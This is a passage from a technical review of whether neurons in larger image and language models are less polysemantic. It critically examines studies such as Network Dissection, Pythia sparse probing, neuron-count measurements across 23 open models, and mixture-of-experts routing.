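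Capacity is also only indirectly related to mixed neurons, because it stays the same if all the features' directions rotate together. Two features could each have a full dimension but lie diagonally between two neurons' axes, and then both neurons would respond to both features. Scherlis and colleagues mention this cause of polysemanticity but do not study it.

### Wider layers in image classifiers

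*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) included an early test of width. It widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 neurons to 768 and replaced the fully connected layers that normally follow with an average of each neuron's activation over the image. After training on photographs of scenes, the wide version was about half a percentage point less accurate than the original.

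The wide layer had many more concept detectors, which are neurons whose active regions overlap enough with a labelled concept, and together they covered more concepts. However, this does not show that its neurons were less mixed. The share of detectors would be the same if one network had 100 among 256 neurons and another had 300 among 768. The count also used only each neuron's best label, so a second meaning would not affect it. Because the researchers changed the later layers too, width may not explain the whole increase.

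When Bau and colleagues widened the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 neurons, the number of different concepts did not rise significantly. They suggested that AlexNet may be unable to separate any more concepts, or that more concepts would not help it recognise scenes. If more concepts would not help, the widest layers would have more neurons than they need, and a shortage of neurons could not explain any remaining mixed neurons.

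They also found a greater number of distinct concepts in ResNet than in VGG, GoogLeNet or AlexNet, and attributed this to depth. But the last convolutional layer of their ResNet has 2,048 neurons, eight times as many as AlexNet's, so it had more chances to match a concept.

### People's judgements of larger image models

Zimmermann and colleagues tested people instead of matching neurons to labels. Their nine image models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images.

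For each model, they picked each of 84 units by choosing a random layer and then a random unit within it. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it. They then had to say which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model when the examples were real photographs. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and none of the newer models scored higher than GoogLeNet. Training on more images did not raise the average, although it may have changed which layers people found easiest. People did better on later layers in the two CLIP models, which were trained on the larger collection, but this trend was much weaker in the same designs trained on ImageNet.

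This is evidence that scale alone does not make units easier to recognise, but the task is not a good test of mixing. If the nine examples for a cat-and-car neuron include both cats and cars, a participant can easily choose a new picture of a car over one of a lamp, even though the neuron is mixed. The task also used the images that activated each unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it with less extreme images for two models, accuracy dropped sharply, even with images from the 99th percentile of activation.

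A later control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found another problem. It replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, which should reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, probably by ruling out the image that looked like the weakly activating examples.

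The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Against the new baselines, ResNet-50 scores 23 percentage points above chance and ViT-B/32 about 26, so the larger model now scores higher. The two models also differ in design, and one reversed ranking does not establish a trend, but small differences in the original scores are unreliable.

Colin and colleagues also used a task without this shortcut, in which people clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new image. They tested sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. A smaller vision transformer scored 80.3 and a larger one of the same design 86, where 50 is chance. Since the autoencoder is meant to separate mixed features, this difference suggests that size can affect how easily people recognise a feature even when neuron sharing is not the main issue. Training mattered more than size in this comparison.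 DINOv2, which is about as large as the larger transformer but learned without labels, scored 71.

*Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) used an automated measure to compare more than 70 million units from 835 image models. Units in more accurate models tended to be less interpretable, and interpretability also fell as models became more accurate during training. More accurate models are often larger, but they differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

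### One car neuron or many

Comparing versions of one network avoids some of these problems. Cammarata trained versions of his improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that they were broadly readable at every size. The smaller networks had a single neuron that covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for specific kinds instead.

This would mean that a shortage of neurons does make features share them, but that the features sharing a neuron are related. A network with too few neurons would use the same neuron for sports cars and vans, whereas under superposition it might pair sports cars with dogs because the two rarely appear together.

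A small network may have fewer neurons than the categories it must distinguish, but this does not by itself require neurons with unrelated meanings. Ten neurons that are each either on or off have 1,024 possible patterns, enough to give each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories its own. The neurons could stand for broad properties such as "animal", "metal" and "indoors", and later layers could recognise a category from its combination of properties, although real categories would not divide up so neatly.

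Cammarata judged for himself which groupings were coherent, and this is the weak point. Someone who expects small networks to have broad neurons could describe a mixture of cars, boats and fridges as "large metal objects". A fairer test would take neurons from the smallest network and find which neurons in the largest one respond to the same images. People who don't know the hypothesis would then judge whether those neurons' meanings are more closely related than the meanings of randomly chosen neurons.

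The results also come from a network that Cammarata had already improved in other ways, and such changes do not always make neurons easier to interpret. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalization, a common aid to training, significantly reduced the number of concept detectors in AlexNet without making it less accurate. They suggested that batch normalization makes it easier for the network to rotate its features away from the neurons' axes. The effect of size may therefore depend on the network's design.

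### Individual features in larger language models

Gurnee and colleagues compared seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each feature, they trained a classifier on 256 neurons, retrained it on only the neurons with the largest weights, and repeated this until one neuron was left. If the classifier was nearly as accurate with one neuron as with many, the model represented the feature sparsely.

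On average, larger models represented features more sparsely, but the trend varied between kinds of feature:

| Kind of feature | In larger models |
|---|---|
| Programming languages; facts about people | Sparser |
| Parts of speech; compound words | Little change |
| Some simple properties of the text | Less sparse |

They think two processes explain most of this. Models may learn features in order of usefulness, so even small models detect parts of speech, but only larger ones have neurons for rarer features. Larger models may also split a feature among more specific neurons. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet.

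Splitting can make a model look more mixed when its neurons have become more specific. Suppose a text contains 900 words in capitals, 300 of each of three kinds. In the small model, one neuron fires on all 900 and on nothing else, so its F1 score for detecting words in capitals is 1. In the larger model, the best neuron fires only on the 300 words of one kind. Its precision is 1 but its recall is 1/3, which gives an F1 score of 0.5, even though it too has a clear meaning.

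Model size also affects the comparison in the opposite direction. Gurnee and colleagues reported the best layer for each feature, and the largest model has 32 layers while the smallest has six. More neurons and layers give more chances to find a good match, even if the typical neuron is no less mixed. The rise in average sparsity is good evidence that larger models contain more neurons that match certain features well, but weak evidence that a smaller share of their neurons are mixed.

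Individual neurons also seem to matter less in larger models. Switching off one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest. The largest model may have other neurons that do the same job or can compensate.

*Neurons in Large Language Models*, by Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis, found that larger models have more token detectors, which respond to particular tokens, and more dead neurons, which never fired on the text tested. The token detectors fit the idea that when a model has more neurons, each can have a narrower role, but the dead neurons are harder to reconcile with a shortage of neurons, unless they detect things too rare to appear in that text.

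Bills and colleagues scored GPT-4's descriptions of neurons by how well they predicted the neurons' activations. Scores tended to be lower for larger models, partly because larger models have more layers and later layers scored lower. As with the comparison of layers, the neurons in larger models could be more mixed, or they could respond to more abstract features that are harder to describe and simulate.

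### Neurons kept on each token

In November 2026, inneratom-ai tested a different effect of scale in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their MLP neurons on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models.

The method, which follows Tigges and colleagues, keeps the neurons with the strongest activations in each layer for each token and sets the rest to zero. When Tigges and colleagues did this to one model, its loss rose by 2.9%. Here, inneratom-ai fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the share of neurons to keep, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

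The share fell with size in all four families of dense models, but the number of neurons rose. The table shows the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, which have 18 and 62 layers:

| | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the model | about 37,000 | about 1.33 million | 36 |
| Share kept | 37.9% | 21.5% | 0.57 |
| Neurons kept per token | about 14,000 | about 286,000 | 20.5 |
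| Average kept per layer | about 780 | about 4,600 | 6 |

The number of neurons kept rises because the total grows much faster than the share kept falls. The total grew 36-fold while the share fell to 0.57 of its starting value, so the number kept grew about 20.5-fold. On average, each doubling of the total multiplied the number kept by about 1.8. That factor would have been 2 if the share had stayed constant, and 1 if each token had needed a fixed number of neurons. Much of the increase comes from added layers, since the number kept per layer grew only sixfold.

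The other families show the same direction over narrower ranges of size:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Factors other than size also matter. The 2-billion-parameter Granite model needs more neurons per token than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of two mixture-of-experts Granite models, the larger needs more neurons per token, but most of the difference comes from its additional layers.

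The fixed percentage makes the test slightly stricter for larger models. For example, a 2.9% rise would be 0.087 for a small model with a loss of 3.0, but only 0.058 for a larger model with a loss of 2.0. The larger model may therefore have to keep more neurons just to meet the tighter limit.

The counts also depend on selecting neurons by activation strength. A strongly active neuron with a short output vector may add less to the residual stream than a weakly active one with a long output vector. Ranking neurons by their effect on the prediction might therefore meet the same limit with fewer than the 286,000 neurons needed when ranking by activation strength.

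### Why needing more neurons is not the same as mixing

The number of neurons kept per token does not measure how many meanings each neuron has. For the word "banks", a small model might use one neuron for nouns and another for plurals. A larger model might also use neurons for finance, British English and formal reports. The larger model needs more neurons for this token because it represents more features of the text, even though each neuron has one meaning.

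A model could use very few neurons per token and still have mixed neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which usually only one neuron fired at a time, and those neurons still responded to several features.

The share of neurons kept is somewhat more informative. The largest Gemma model keeps 21.5% of its neurons on each token, so the average neuron is kept on 21.5% of tokens. A neuron that mattered only for Colorado would be kept on far fewer than 1% of tokens. So the model's neurons cannot all be that narrow and kept only when their subject comes up.

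This still doesn't mean the average neuron is polysemantic. A neuron for nouns could be useful on a fifth of all tokens and have one meaning. The average also doesn't show how activity is spread across neurons. A fifth of them could be active on nearly every token while the rest are very selective, or all of them could be active on about a fifth of tokens.

The fall from 37.9% to 21.5% means the average neuron in the largest model is kept on a smaller share of tokens. This could be because neurons become more specific as models grow, as in Cammarata's car example, or because larger models have more neurons that hardly ever fire. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to examine what the neurons respond to, not just count them.

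### What expert routing changes

Mixture-of-experts models have many neurons but use only some of them on each token, so their neurons might be less mixed. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared them with dense models by training classifiers to recognise 58 concepts using 1 to 64 neurons. The concepts came from grammar, program code, ordinary text and LaTeX, a typesetting language.

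In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often did almost as well as many, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. The advantage of mixture-of-experts models was larger in those that send each token to a smaller share of their experts. It was smallest in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, and larger in models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

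Herbst and colleagues also compared OLMoE with the dense OLMo-7B. Both have about 7 billion parameters, but OLMoE uses only about 1 billion for each token. OLMoE did better, which they take as strong evidence that sparse routing matters more than size.

However, they tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. They acknowledge that the router has already done some of the sorting by then, and that this can greatly affect the scores. In a test set where half the tokens are Python code, a classifier that labels every token as Python has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. If the router sends an expert tokens that are 90% Python, the same classifier has an F1 score of 0.95. Sparser routing could make such unbalanced sets more common and so raise scores without making any neuron more specific.

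Choosing the best expert adds a further advantage. Herbst and colleagues started with 5,000 tokens per concept and set aside a quarter for testing. If a router spread these tokens evenly and sent each one to 6% of the experts, each expert would receive about 300 tokens per concept, including about 75 for testing. Scores from so few tokens vary a lot by chance, so the expert that scores best among hundreds or thousands will often have done so by luck.

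The 23-model study found direct evidence that sorting tokens can make neurons look more selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on fewer distinct tokens. Expert neurons looked unusually selective only when inneratom-ai measured them on the tokens the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means clustering instead of the router.

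For example, a hypothetical neuron might fire on "return" in program code and on "verdict" in legal text. If its expert receives only code, every strong firing is on "return", and the neuron looks less mixed than it would if the expert received both kinds of text. Any method that separates code from legal text would have the same effect, so the neuron's apparent clarity comes partly from how the text is sorted.

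That clarity counts if the purpose is to describe the model in normal use, where the neuron never receives legal text and "return" correctly describes what it does. But the description depends on the router, and might fail if the router sends an unusual prompt to a different expert than usual. The result also doesn't show that training made the neuron itself more specific than one in a dense model.

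This objection may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. inneratom-ai has not yet run the k-means test on this model, and notes that the model's routing depends much less on the current token.

inneratom-ai did recount how many neurons that model uses. Counting the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched, raises the share they kept from 7.8% to about 18%. If that expert has 512 neurons, this is 832 of 4,608 neurons per layer. When inneratom-ai ranked all these neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same 2.9% limit. That is about 550 neurons per layer instead of 832.
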